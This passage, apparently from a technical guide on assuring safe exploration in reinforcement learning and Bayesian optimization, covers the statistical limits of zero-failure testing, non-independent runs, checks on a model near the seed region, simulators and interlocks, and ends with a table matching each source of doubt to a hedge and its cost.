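If one run has a violation, getting the limit below 1% takes 473 runs instead of 299. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies this kind of limit to learned policies, separates the confidence level from the acceptable risk. A 95% confidence level describes how sure the assessor is of the limit, but whether a 3% limit is low enough depends on the consequences of a failure.

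*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites a claim that 14 runs may be enough to show 90% reliability with 90% confidence. The calculation above gives 22, so the smaller number must depend on a further assumption, and the assessor should ask what it is.

The bound also fails if the designer adjusted the explorer until it passed. Suppose ten versions each cause a violation in 5% of runs, and the designer tests each one 20 times. There is a 99% chance that at least one version finishes its tests with no violations. The designer therefore has to test the final version in new runs that were not used to choose it.

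Steps within a run don't count as independent runs. A run of 1,000 safe steps seems to put the risk per step below 0.3%, but all the steps share one seed set, one model and one machine. If the lengthscale is wrong on one machine in five, the run may only show that this machine is one of the four where it is right. Separate runs can also fail to be independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous operation.

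Guided exploration adds another problem, because later trials differ from earlier ones. During the first three of Tonini and colleagues' 12 clean rounds, when coverage was still poor, the model's standard deviation at the agent's chosen targets was 6 to 54 times smaller than its average over the test points. The agent was mostly aiming for places where the model's uncertainty was low, so the clean rounds provide little evidence about safety elsewhere. Even if the 12 rounds had been independent, they would have been consistent with a 22% chance of a violation in each round.

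Simulated records have the same limits. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) recorded no violations in 100 runs per experiment, even for a SafeOpt variant whose safety, the paper notes, depends on the kernel and its settings. This result puts the violation rate below 3% for the simulated car with the settings tested, but it doesn't limit the rate for other settings.

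### Why data from the seed region aren't enough

Coverage tests need data from the places where the agent will rely on the model. Before exploration, only data from around the seed set are safe to collect. Collecting data further out means taking the risk that the test is supposed to assess.

A badly wrong model can pass every simple test near the seed. Suppose the cosine machine's model has a lengthscale of 3 and one exact reading at the seed, and the assessor takes 100 more readings spread evenly within 0.5 of it. All 100 fall within two predicted standard deviations of the predicted mean. The average squared error is 0.98 times the predicted variance, very close to the ratio of 1 expected from a correct model. Yet an agent using this model goes to 1.42, well outside the safe range.

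Testing the errors together reveals more than testing each one alone. The readings at 0.5 and −0.5 are each 1.7 standard deviations too low, which isn't alarming for either one. But under the model, with such a long lengthscale, errors on opposite sides of the seed should have opposite signs, with a correlation of −0.97. The squared Mahalanobis distance, which Valentin recommends when a prediction has several parts, accounts for this correlation. It is 208 here, whereas a correct model would give a value above 6 for two readings only 5% of the time.

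The joint test works because the cosine bends as sharply near the seed as anywhere else. If safety were almost constant near the seed and dropped steeply at 1, as it can when a controller becomes unstable, no test of readings taken near the seed could reveal the drop. The assessor would need outside knowledge, such as the physics of the machine.

An agent can extend the tested region gradually by taking small steps and checking each reading against a prediction made beforehand. Suppose it uses the same wrong lengthscale of 3 and measures at 0.25 and then at 0.5. The first reading is 0.9 standard deviations lower than predicted, and the second is about 14 lower. The agent can stop there, where the true safety is 0.71. But if the readings have noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the second error would typically be only 1.8 standard deviations, and the agent would continue. Repeating readings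 helps but takes more trials. Small steps also can't protect against a drop in safety that is narrower than the step.

A simulator can supply data from beyond the boundary without risk, but it may share the model's errors. If the designer took the lengthscale from the simulator, a test in that simulator will confirm it even if both are wrong. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* leaves how to produce safety evidence from simulation to future work. The assessor can at least compare the simulator with the real machine near the seed set, and vary the simulator's physics as in step 3.

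Independent sensors, such as a force sensor or temperature switch that cuts the power, can catch errors that the model can't because they don't use its lengthscale. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* advises combining its explorer with physical interlocks and emergency shutdown conditions on safety-critical machines. But a sensor detects danger only once it has begun, so the machine must be able to stop before harm occurs.

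### Matching each doubt to a hedge

| What is in doubt | Hedge | Cost | What the designer still has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthscale | Use the shortest plausible value | Slower exploration | The true value is no shorter, and the kernel family is suitable |
| Norm bound | Certify points using a slope limit and a noise limit | A smaller certified safe set if the slope limit is high | The slope limit holds beyond the measured points |
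| Width of the confidence band, where some failures are acceptable | Widen the band after each violation | Accidents before the band is wide enough | The agent survives and recognizes every violation |
| Noise | Use confidence bounds that allow for very large errors | More cautious exploration | The norm bound is valid |
| Cost critic | Train several critics on different data and use the highest estimate | The agent rejects more safe actions | The critics don't share the same error |
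| Shield's probabilities | Plan for the worst value in an interval | Many more samples, or many blocked actions | The model includes every possible outcome |
| Changing dynamics | Plan for the worst conditions the machine could meet | Lower performance in good conditions | The planned range includes the worst conditions |
| Behaviour beyond the seed region | Take small steps and check each prediction | More trials | Safety can't drop below the threshold within one step |
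| Errors nobody has thought of | Add independent sensors and an emergency stop | Extra hardware and interrupted runs | The sensors detect the danger in time to stop |
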